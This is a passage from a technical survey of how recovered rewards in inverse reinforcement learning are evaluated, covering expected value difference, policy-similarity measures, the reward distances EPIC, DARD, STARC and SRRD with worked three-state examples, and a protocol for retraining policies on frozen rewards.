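Raw EVDs from papers with different discount factors are not comparable. In some environments, the discount factor also changes which policy is optimal. Many robot benchmarks report undiscounted return even though the agent optimised discounted return.

**Deterministic or stochastic policies.** Levine and colleagues scored deterministic policies because stochastic ones would unfairly penalise maximum-margin methods, which don't assume a noisy expert. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) used stochastic policies because its method assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert. The choice matters because a stochastic policy depends on the scale of the reward. The next table compares the two versions in the three-state example.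 In the stochastic version, both agents are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and the one that pursues the true reward earns 6.4.

| Recovered reward | EVD, deterministic | EVD, stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 9 | 5.8 |
| True reward × 0.01 | 0 | 3.3 |
| True reward × 100 | 0 | −2.6 |

The last two rewards rank all policies correctly. Multiplying the reward by 0.01 makes the agent act almost at random, while multiplying it by 100 makes the agent almost deterministic, so it earns more than the reference policy and the EVD is negative. The stochastic version is reasonable for methods that recover a scale under the same noise model, but misleading for methods that leave the scale arbitrary.

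A solver that stops too early can produce a poor policy even from the true reward. Value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, starts with all values at zero and passes reward information back by one state per sweep. In a row of 100 states with a reward only in the last one, the first 50 states still have a value of zero after 50 sweeps, so an agent that starts at the left-hand end has no reason to move right. Evaluators should therefore run the true reward through the same solver they use for recovered rewards. Any EVD above 0 in that run comes from the solver.

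**Reference policies.** If the expert in the example is the Boltzmann-rational agent that earns 6.4, the optimal policy has a normalised return of 1.79, and the policy from Reward 2 has −0.94 instead of −0.53. The lower reference is also less standard than its name suggests. An untrained network might always go left, for example, in which case its return would be 0 and Reward 2 would also score 0.

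Adversarial training can be unstable, so the last policy may be much worse than the best checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint by its true return uses information that a user without the true reward wouldn't have. It also tends to overstate performance, because the highest measured score is partly luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average. The last checkpoint is a fairer default. An evaluator can instead select a checkpoint by a measure that doesn't use the true reward, then score it on fresh episodes.

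### Different calculations under the same name

Several papers cite Levine and colleagues, or use their term, but calculate something else.

| Work | Policies compared | Reward used to value them |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | True policy and the deterministic policy from the recovered reward | True |
| Kalweit and colleagues | Stochastic policies from the true and recovered rewards | True |
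| Ju | Optimal policy and one from a learned distribution over rewards | True |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A planner's candidate trajectories and those closest to a human drive | Recovered |

The third row refers to *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019), whose method returns a probability distribution over reward weights. The paper defines EVD for a reward drawn from the distribution, but its main comparison scores the distribution's mean. The EVD of the mean can differ a lot from the EVD of a draw. Suppose a method gives equal probability to the true reward and Reward 2 in the three-state example. Their mean is 0.75 in A and 1 in C, so an agent that optimises it goes right and has an EVD of 0. An agent that optimises a single draw has an EVD of 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. Scoring the mean is appropriate if a user would deploy the mean reward, but it doesn't show that typical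 draws are safe to optimise.

Ju's figures must also be on a different scale from the definition. His Objectworld has true rewards of 1, −1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, so every policy's expected return is between −10 and 10 and no EVD can exceed 20. He reports values from 11.3 to 48.9 for four methods. A sum or norm over the 100 cells could explain the larger numbers. In another experiment, Ju draws rewards from the distribution and keeps only those with an EVD below a threshold. The rewards he keeps have EVDs of about 10.2, so the distribution contains some rewards that look different but are of similar quality. The experiment doesn't measure how often a user would draw one, and a user without the true reward couldn't apply the filter.

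*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) departs further from the original calculation. The researchers tuned a driving planner's reward weights from recorded human drives, so they had no true reward. In each planning cycle, the planner generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories and assigns higher probabilities to those with higher values under the current learned weights. The paper's "EVD" is the expected value of all the candidates minus the expected value of those closest to the human's path, with both valued under the same weights.

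The expected value difference fell by 67% on curvy roads and 63% on straight ones during training. Rosbach and colleagues use it to track convergence, which is reasonable, but it can't show that the reward is right, because setting every weight to zero would also reduce it to zero. Maximum entropy training also tries to match the features of the planner's trajectories to the human's, and once the features match, so do expected values computed as weighted sums of them. A better check in the same paper is the expected distance between the planner's candidates and the human's path, based on position and heading. This distance fell by 54% on curvy roads and 44% on straight ones, which is evidence of closer imitation, and its units don't change with the reward weights.

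Shared code reduces these differences. Levine and colleagues published their MATLAB programs and full result tables, and Jin and colleagues used those programs to run most of the competing methods. Researchers who write their own evaluation code should state the formula they used, including the start distribution and the type of policy.

### One Objectworld comparison in detail

Kalweit and colleagues compared their methods with maximum entropy IRL on Objectworld, using a 32-by-32 grid with 50 coloured objects and a nonlinear reward. Inverse action-value iteration (IAVI) calculates a reward directly from the expert's action probabilities and the known dynamics. Inverse Q-learning estimates the same quantities from recorded transitions. Unlike ordinary maximum entropy IRL, neither method has to solve the whole MDP again after each change to the reward. A variant of maximum entropy IRL reduces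 computation by performing only one sweep of value iteration per update.

The dataset had 1.7 million transitions, with actions distributed exactly as a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose them. Each method ran until its reward changed by less than 0.0001 between iterations. The table gives each method's time to convergence and its mean EVD over five training runs, using stochastic policies.

| Method | EVD | Time |
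|---|---|---|
| IAVI | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning | 1.47 | 21.06 minutes |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 11.58 | 8.08 hours |
| Maximum entropy IRL, one sweep per update | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

IAVI should exactly recover the expert's behaviour when it has the true action probabilities. Kalweit and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.09 to stopping the iterations before exact convergence. The result is good evidence that the method is fast and that the program works.

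The result is weaker evidence that IAVI is the better choice for real demonstrations. The expert follows the model that IAVI assumes, and the stochastic EVD also suits that model. The maximum entropy baseline can represent only rewards that are linear in the features, and Objectworld was designed to have a nonlinear reward. The dataset is also unusually large, with an average of about 330 transitions for each of the grid's 5,120 state-action pairs. The largest Objectworld test by Levine and colleagues had 128 demonstrations of eight steps, or 1,024 transitions in all.

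Kalweit and colleagues also found that the ranking changed with the number of demonstrations. A maximum entropy method with a neural-network reward generalised very well with 8 to 256 trajectories, because it could share information between similar states. IAVI and inverse Q-learning, which learn each state separately, overtook it only above 256 trajectories. At 512, the neural-network method had high variance and a much larger EVD. A user with 50 demonstrations should therefore choose a different method than a user with a million transitions, though this is not visible from the main table alone. These comparisons also lack a transfer test, which could not be applied to methods that learn each state separately.

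### Policy measures that need no true reward

EVD, ILE and normalised return all require the true reward. Without it, an evaluator can still compare the learned policy's behaviour with the demonstrator's.

Action agreement is the simplest comparison. Arora and Doshi call it learned behaviour accuracy and define it as the percentage of demonstrated state-action pairs for which the learned policy chooses the demonstrated action. They also suggest testing on demonstrations withheld from the learner to see whether it generalises.

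The feature-expectation gap measures how far the policy's expected discounted feature totals are from the expert's. For a vector of features $\phi$, the policy's expected totals are $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$. The evaluator estimates the expert's totals by averaging over the demonstrations, then takes the length of the difference between the two vectors.

Visitation divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state. The discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ is

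$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

One common divergence is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for policies that never visit the same state.

The table below shows the three measures for the three-state example. The demonstration lasts 20 steps, one in B and 19 in C. The only feature is whether the agent is in an end cell (A or C).

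| Policy | True return | Action agreement | Feature gap | Visitation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right everywhere | 9 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Left in B, right elsewhere | 0 | 95% | 4.26 | 0.90 |
| Left in C, right elsewhere | 4.74 | 5% | 4.26 | 0.43 |
| Left everywhere (Reward 2) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.90 |

Action agreement is misleading for the second policy, which differs from the demonstrator in one state. That state is the only way to C, so the agent moves back and forth between A and B and earns nothing. The third policy agrees on only 5% of the steps but earns more than half the optimal return. Arora and Doshi raise this objection to comparing policies directly, noting that one action may be crucial to the task but a count of matching actions gives it no extra weight. Action agreement can also penalise a learner for taking a different but equally good route.

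The feature gap fails on the last policy because the agent spends as much time in an end cell as the demonstrator does, but in the wrong one. A small gap guarantees a small loss only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, as feature matching assumes. The gap also depends on the features' units, since a speed in metres per second can outweigh a count of collisions. Demonstrations that stop early create another error. In the example, the demonstrator's discounted total is 7.78 over 20 steps, but would be 9 if the same behaviour continued forever. Cutting both policies off at the same step removes this error.

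Visitation distance detects both failures here. If the reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and 1, the loss in return can't exceed the total variation distance divided by $1-\gamma$, and all four policies in the table lose exactly that much. The bound weakens as the range of rewards grows. Moving 1% of the discounted visits from a harmless state to one with a reward of −100 lowers the return by 10 when the discount factor is 0.9, although the distance is only 0.01. Like action agreement, visitation distance penalises an equally good route through different states. It is also hard to estimate in continuous environments, where two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state. The evaluator then has to group states into bins or train a classifier, and the score depends on how well that works.

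## Comparing the recovered reward with the true one

Expected value difference (EVD) measures a reward only by the policy it produces, so it misses the ranking error in Reward 3. An evaluator who has the true reward can instead compare its values directly with those of the recovered reward on the same steps. The comparison must ignore differences due to scale and potential shaping but still detect those that affect behaviour.

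### Correlation per step and per episode

The simplest comparison is correlation. The evaluator collects a sample of steps, computes both rewards for each step, and calculates Pearson's coefficient,

$$\rho(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. It equals 1 if one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so any change that keeps the steps in order leaves it the same. That is too lenient for rewards. Suppose one plan earns 10 once and another earns 1 on each of five steps. Cutting the 10 to 2 leaves every rank unchanged, but the second plan is now better.

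Garg and colleagues reported in 2021 that IQ-Learn's reward on Hopper had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the true reward, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a method that gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every learner step 0. Readers need to know whether such correlations are per step or per episode, because Hopper's survival bonus means that even a constant positive reward, summed over each episode, would correlate strongly with the true return when episodes vary in length.

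IQ-Learn fares worse in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which introduced a method called LFIRL. LFIRL learns a policy first and then a reward, instead of alternating between improving the two. The policy is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an expert-like action through many small corrections. If the demonstrator fits the maximum-entropy model, each correction points in the direction that increases the action's value. LFIRL uses these directions to reconstruct the action values, then derives the reward from them in the same way as IQ-Learn.

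Chen and colleagues tested the recovered rewards in three ways. In three mazes and a simulated kitchen, they trained a new agent on the reward and scored its performance. On the Adroit pen task and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, they checked whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones. On all six tasks, they also correlated the recovered and true rewards over the same state-action samples. The table shows six of their nine methods. DIFO is an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator.

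| Method | Pearson, six-task average | Spearman, six-task average | Pearson, Push-T | Spearman, Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

LFIRL had the highest Pearson correlation on five tasks and the highest Spearman correlation on five, though not the same five. On Push-T, LFIRL was highest on one coefficient and DIFO on the other. IQ-Learn's Pearson correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.65, far below its 0.99 on Hopper. These results may both be right because the tasks differ, but a method's correlation on one task is a poor predictor of its correlation on another.

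The three kinds of test can also disagree. On Push-T, the offline maximum-likelihood method's reward correlated positively with the true one but classified only 43% of trajectories correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A recovered reward can correlate with the true one on single steps and still rank whole trajectories in the wrong order when the steps are added up.

LFIRL's correlations also depend on a choice that the demonstrations don't determine. Its first stage recovers the action values only up to an unknown offset $b(s)$ in each state. Changing the offset changes the recovered reward by $b(s) - \gamma b(s')$, which is potential shaping with $\Phi = -b$. Chen and colleagues choose the offset mainly by keeping the implied rewards small. If the true reward is similarly small, the correlation will be high, but a reward recovered with another offset could explain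 the behaviour equally well and correlate badly with the true one.

### How correlation misjudges equivalent rewards

In the three-state example, Pearson correlation with the true reward is higher for the worse reward. Reward 1 ranks every policy correctly, but its correlation over the six possible steps is −0.40. Reward 2 sends the agent to the wrong end, yet its correlation is 0.19. The gap widens when the sample includes only the demonstrator's own steps, which are the step from B to C and the step that stays in C. From the first to the second, the true reward rises from 0 to 1 while Reward 1 falls from 4 to 0, so Reward 1's correlation is −1, while Reward 2's is 1.

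Correlating the returns of whole episodes can help, because shaping changes the return of every long episode from a given start state by the same amount. The correlation over the three earlier plans from B (staying in C, shuttling, and staying in A) is 1 for Reward 1, 0.77 for Reward 3 and −0.54 for Reward 2, which ranks the rewards correctly.

This stops working when episodes start in different states. An agent that always goes right has a true return of 8.1 from A, 9 from B and 10 from C. Its returns under Reward 1 are 8.1, 4 and 0, so the correlation over these episodes is almost exactly −1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves that with at least two possible start states, shaping can bring the correlation between the returns of any two rewards arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. Short episodes that end in different states cause a similar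 problem, because discounting no longer makes the last state's potential negligible.

### EPIC step by step

Gleave and colleagues proposed removing the shaping from the rewards before correlating them. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero for two different rewards if they are equivalent. Calculating it takes three steps.

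**Canonicalise.** The evaluator chooses a distribution over states and one over actions, draws states $S$ and $S'$ and an action $A$ independently from them, and replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward of a step and subtracts $\Phi(s')$ from the average reward of steps that leave $s'$. The second term of the formula uses that average to cancel $\gamma\Phi(s')$. The third term cancels $\Phi(s)$ in the same way, and the last removes what is left, including any constant. All shaped versions of a reward therefore have the same canonical form.

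The evaluator chooses a coverage distribution, which is a weighted set of transitions, and computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over it.

**Convert to a distance.** The EPIC distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

In the three-state example, take all states and actions as equally likely. Under Reward 1, the average reward over steps to every possible next state is −4.5 from C, −0.5 from B and −1/6 overall. The step from B to C has a reward of 4, so its canonical value is

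$$4 + 0.9(-4.5) + 0.5 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.6.$$

Under the true reward, the same calculation gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 - 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$. For all three rewards, the canonical value depends only on where the step ends.

| Step ends in | True reward | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Reward 1 matches exactly, so its distance is 0. Reward 2 has a correlation of 0.19 over the six possible steps, which gives a distance of about 0.64. If the evaluator uses only steps between B and C and averages over those two states, Reward 2's distance drops to 0 because it equals the true reward there.

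Because EPIC is a pseudometric, it satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to query. An evaluator can build a proxy that is easier to query and within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true reward, then compare every recovered reward with the proxy. Each recovered reward's distance to the true reward is at most $\epsilon$ more than its distance to the proxy.

EPIC can also detect a difference between rewards that doesn't show up in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a 3-by-3 grid with a cliff. When every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, so a test of the trained policy would find no difference. When the agent can slip, only one of them makes a detour around the cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

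### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on EVD for environments with finitely many states and actions:

$$\mathrm{EVD}(\hat R) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. At every time step, the probability that either optimal policy takes a given transition must be at most $K$ times that transition's weight in the coverage distribution. If the evaluator compared the rewards on every transition that an agent optimising either of them would make, a small distance therefore guarantees a small loss.

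The example shows why the condition matters. When coverage is limited to B and C, no value of $K$ is large enough, because an agent that optimises Reward 2 moves from B to A, and that transition has no weight. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing even though the distance is 0, and the actual loss is 9. With equal weight on all six transitions, $K=6$ is enough, but the bound for Reward 2 is more than 350. The theorem is useful for showing that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but its bound is far too loose to use as a safety margin.

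The bound also holds for unseen dynamics, as long as the coverage condition still holds there. It is only an upper bound on the loss, so a large distance does not imply a large loss. Reward 3, for example, has an EPIC distance of 0.31 but an EVD of 0. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and every policy has the same return.

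"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" recommends comparing rewards on a broad range of plausible transitions. Transitions from an expert alone cover too little, while pairing states at random gives weight to transitions that can't happen. The paper tests this advice with a reward called Mirage, built for a maze in which an agent moves around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its measured distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert. The distance rose to 0.397 on transitions from a mixture of the two policies, because the mixture often got around the wall and then wandered off.

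### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from C to A. Reward 1 has a value for that jump (−9) only because its formula accepts any next state. If an IRL method had stored Reward 1 as one number for each state and action, the jump would get the same value as the ordinary step. The shaping would no longer cancel, and the EPIC distance would rise from 0 to 0.48, even though the agent's behaviour in this environment would not change.

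Neural networks have a similar problem, since their output for an impossible transition is a guess far from the training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replaced EPIC's random next states with draws from a model of the environment. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

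where $S'$ is a possible next state after $s$ and $S''$ is a possible next state after $s'$. The final term can still pair states that no action connects, but they are usually close together. For the stored version of Reward 1, DARD gives a distance of 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how the evaluator samples the actions in that term.

DARD requires a transition model and assumes that the dynamics won't change much between testing and use. Wulfe and colleagues found that it works badly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in a robot task with tiny time steps and a reward for being close to the goal. Subtracting the local average then leaves mostly noise. They illustrate this with the same maze task that Gleave and colleagues used. They also gave no bound on lost return for DARD.

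### STARC and its two bounds

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison, that provides both upper and lower bounds. A STARC distance also begins by canonicalising, but it removes both potential shaping and the movement of reward between possible outcomes of the same action. It then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

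The easiest canonical form to compute is

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of any fixed policy $\pi$ under the reward $R$, and $S'$ is the actual next state. This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The three-state example uses a random policy for $\pi$, ordinary Euclidean lengths, and a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the result with the earlier measures.

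| Measure | Reward 1 | Reward 3 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation over six steps | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| EVD from B | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Reward 2's STARC distance from the true reward is greater than 0.71, the distance of an unrelated reward, because Reward 2 favours the wrong direction in both A and B. Reward 1's distance stays at 0 even when a method stores it as one number for each state and action, because the formula uses only possible transitions.

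The two theorems bound the true return lost by switching from one policy to another that the recovered reward ranks at least as high. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. By the first theorem, the loss is at most a constant times the product of the STARC distance and the full range of true returns. By the second, some switch loses at least a smaller constant times that product. The worst loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen version of the distance.

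This worst case explains why Reward 3 has a distance of 0.25 despite its EVD of 0. Reward 3 ranks settling in A above shuttling, but switching from shuttling to settling loses 4.74 out of a range of 9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC lacks both guarantees when the loss is measured against the range of returns. Two rewards can have the same huge values on transitions that never happen, which keeps their EPIC distance near 0, but differ in the small values that determine which policy is better. EPIC's own bound still holds in that case, but it is proportional to the size of the reward, including those huge values.

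STARC's main computational burden is estimating the value function. In large environments, the evaluator has to train a network to do this for each reward. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as the policy learning that reward distances are meant to avoid. However, evaluating a random policy is usually easier than finding an optimal one. A related worry is that the dynamics are often unknown, but Skalse and colleagues note that sampled transitions are enough.

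Sampling can still distort the result. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at 0, but the estimate was 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target was at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negated true reward at 1.71. The order is right, but 0.90 on its own would wrongly suggest that the shaped copy differs substantially from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the high value to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute differences. An evaluator should always include a shaped copy and a random reward, so that readers can see what estimates to expect for an equivalent reward and for an unrelated one.

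### Sparse transitions

A recorded dataset contains only a fraction of the possible transitions, and sometimes the rewards are known only for those. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues show how missing transitions affect EPIC in an environment with eight states, where every reward is a constant plus random shaping. Canonicalising should give the same value whatever the shaping, and it does when every transition is sampled. Over 1,000 random potentials, the value has a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the transitions are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

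Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) computes its averages from states that follow one another in the data, then adds four more averages to cancel the shaping that this leaves behind. They prove that the upper bound on its error from leftover shaping is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. The proof assumes that the two samples contain the same transitions, differ only by shaping, and are missing few of the transitions that follow the environment's normal course. They also prove that the performance gap between the two rewards' policies vanishes as the distance goes to 0.

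SRRD needs more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to compare and 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of a million operations and SRRD on the order of a billion. DARD has the same problem.

To test SRRD on IRL output, Nyanhongo and colleagues recovered rewards from the trajectories of different agents, then tried to identify the agent behind each reward from that reward's nearest neighbours. They used seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of reward in each. Of the 28 combinations, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The gains were often modest. With AIRL rewards from the hospital records, for example, accuracy was 63.3% for SRRD, 60.7% for EPIC and 56.5% for a plain correlation. These results show that SRRD detects something characteristic of an agent, but they are weaker evidence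 that the recovered rewards are right, since an IRL method could make the same mistake each time it is applied to the same agent.

### Whether the distances predict behaviour

A distance is useful in practice if rewards closer to the true one produce better policies. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the maze with the wall. They learned four rewards and trained policies on each with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the distances for two kinds of coverage, as well as the average true returns, where values closer to zero are better.

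| Reward | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, mixed policies | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
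| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

With mixed coverage, the distance separates the rewards that work from the ones that don't. It doesn't rank the good ones by performance, since the reward fitted to preferences did better than the true reward after the wall moved. New policies trained on the two AIRL rewards failed, although the policies trained alongside those rewards did well, which the next section discusses. The test is also fairly easy, because it has only six rewards and they fall into two groups that are far apart.

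Wulfe and colleagues made the test harder by comparing learned rewards of more similar quality. On Reacher, a reward fitted to labels produced a return of 82.3 and one fitted to preferences produced 32.8. With random coverage, their EPIC distances from the true reward were 0.182 and 0.165, so EPIC ranked the worse reward slightly closer. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. In their other task, an agent avoids bouncing balls on the way to a goal. A reward fitted to labels had an EPIC distance of 0.69, about that of an unrelated reward, even though policies trained on it performed well. Its DARD distance was 0.028.

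In the bouncing-balls results, a smaller DARD distance also did not mean a higher return. The policy trained on the true reward, at distance 0, had the lowest return, 9.6. The reward fitted to preferences had the largest distance and gave a return of 10.8, while the one fitted to labels gave 12.0. Wulfe and colleagues fitted the labelled reward to a shaped version of the true reward, and they note that shaped rewards can be easier to learn from. DARD ignores shaping, so it can't predict this difference.

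Skalse and colleagues avoided relying on a reinforcement learner by using random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how strongly each of 223 distances and related measures correlated with lost return. They calculated the loss using only optimal policies, so it is closer to EVD than to the worst case in their theorems. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With a poor choice of norms, the correlation for EPIC's canonical rewards fell to 0.052, so researchers who modify a published distance should test it again. These are good results for small random environments with known dynamics, where nearly every kind of reward appears.

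### A near-zero correlation in October 2026

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relationship between EPIC distance and performance. In each of five rounds, a language model writes rewards as code, the program trains policies on them, and the model revises the rewards using the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance from each round's best reward to the benchmark's own reward. They tested four methods on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds each.

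The pooled Spearman correlation between distance and the rank of the benchmark score within each task was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.08 on MuJoCo. The correlation would be clearly negative if closer rewards produced better policies. On individual tasks, it ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Distances did not generally shrink over the rounds. On the robot-arm tasks, they fell significantly in 1 of 40 method-task combinations and rose in 10.

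These rewards don't come from IRL, but an IRL evaluator would use the same measurement. Several features of the design could explain why these results differ from the earlier ones.

The first is the narrow range of rewards, because the study compared only the winner of each round, and most winners were fairly close to the benchmark's reward. Average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3 on the robot-arm tasks, against 0.65 for random rewards. In the maze experiment, the distances that separated success from failure ran from under 0.1 to almost 0.9. Even there, the distance did not correctly order the three best rewards, and the 2026 study consists largely of cases like those. On six of the ten robot-arm tasks, the baseline methods were also near the top score, so there was little difference in performance to predict.

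Coverage may also matter. The researchers sampled 1,024 transitions from a competent policy for each comparison. A new policy starts out incompetent, so it has to learn from the reward in states that a competent policy seldom visits. Mirage showed how a reward can look perfect on the states an expert visits and still produce a policy that fails.

The study also measured outcomes by something other than the return under the benchmark's reward. On the robot-arm tasks, it used the share of successful episodes, while the reward combines terms for reaching, grasping and placing. A very different reward can lead to the same success rate. It also found that the benchmark's rewards for humanoid walking and crawling were easy to exploit, because scripted policies could score well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The EPIC analysis did not include these tasks, but they show that a benchmark's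 reward may be a poor measure of the task.

Finally, each policy had a limited training budget, so an easily learned reward could beat a more faithful one. The study did not vary these factors separately, so it can't show which mattered most. It does rule out the common shortcut of using moderate EPIC distances to choose among several plausible rewards, though a very large distance is good evidence that something is wrong.

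### Low error without low regret

Measuring the recovered reward's average error on held-out data, as in ordinary machine learning, has the same coverage problem. A reward with a low average error can still lead to a large loss of true return, which Fluri and colleagues call an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). This happens mainly because optimising the reward changes which states the agent visits.

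"The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions" proves that, for a given data distribution that covers everything, a low enough expected error in the recovered reward guarantees a small loss. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which the error is that low and the loss is large. An evaluator who knows the distribution can therefore work out what error is low enough, but no single threshold is safe for every distribution.

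The three-state example shows both results. Reward 2 is wrong by 1.5 in A and correct elsewhere. If one test step in a thousand starts in A, the average error is only 0.0015, but the agent still goes left and loses all the reward it could have earned. If the three states have equal weight, the average error is 0.5, which would be easy to notice. An agent starting in B prefers A to C only if the reward in A is above 1, so with equal weights and no error outside A, an average error below one third could not send it the wrong way.

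Fluri and colleagues also show that similar failures remain possible when training penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty limits how far the agent strays from familiar states, but even a brief visit to unfamiliar ones can cause a failure if the recovered reward is wrong there.

An evaluator who has the true reward can check for a mismatch directly by optimising the recovered reward, collecting the steps that the new policy takes, and measuring the error on those steps. For Reward 2, every step after the first starts in A, and the average error rises to almost 1.5.

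## Training a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward

Expected value difference requires an optimal policy for the recovered reward, which no one can compute exactly for a walking robot or a language model. An evaluator can approximate that policy by training a new one on the recovered reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, then measure its true return. The new policy can do far worse than the in-loop policy, whose score robotics papers usually report.

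### The protocol

The test has five steps:

1. Run the IRL method with several random seeds and freeze the final reward from each run.
2. Initialise a new policy at random, without copying weights, value estimates or stored experience from the in-loop policy.
3. Train the new policy on the frozen reward only.
4. Score the new policy on fresh episodes under the true reward, and report the result next to the returns of the in-loop policy, the expert and a random policy.
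5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with several policy seeds for each frozen reward.

Freezing the reward has to include freezing any rescaling. Many programs divide the reward by a running estimate of its size, because a given learning rate suits rewards of a particular scale. If the estimate keeps changing, so does the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze this estimate before retraining in their gridworld experiments. Dividing by a positive constant is harmless, but subtracting an average is safe only when all episodes have the same length, because otherwise it can create termination bias.

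With AIRL, the evaluator also has to choose which quantity to freeze. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the learned function as

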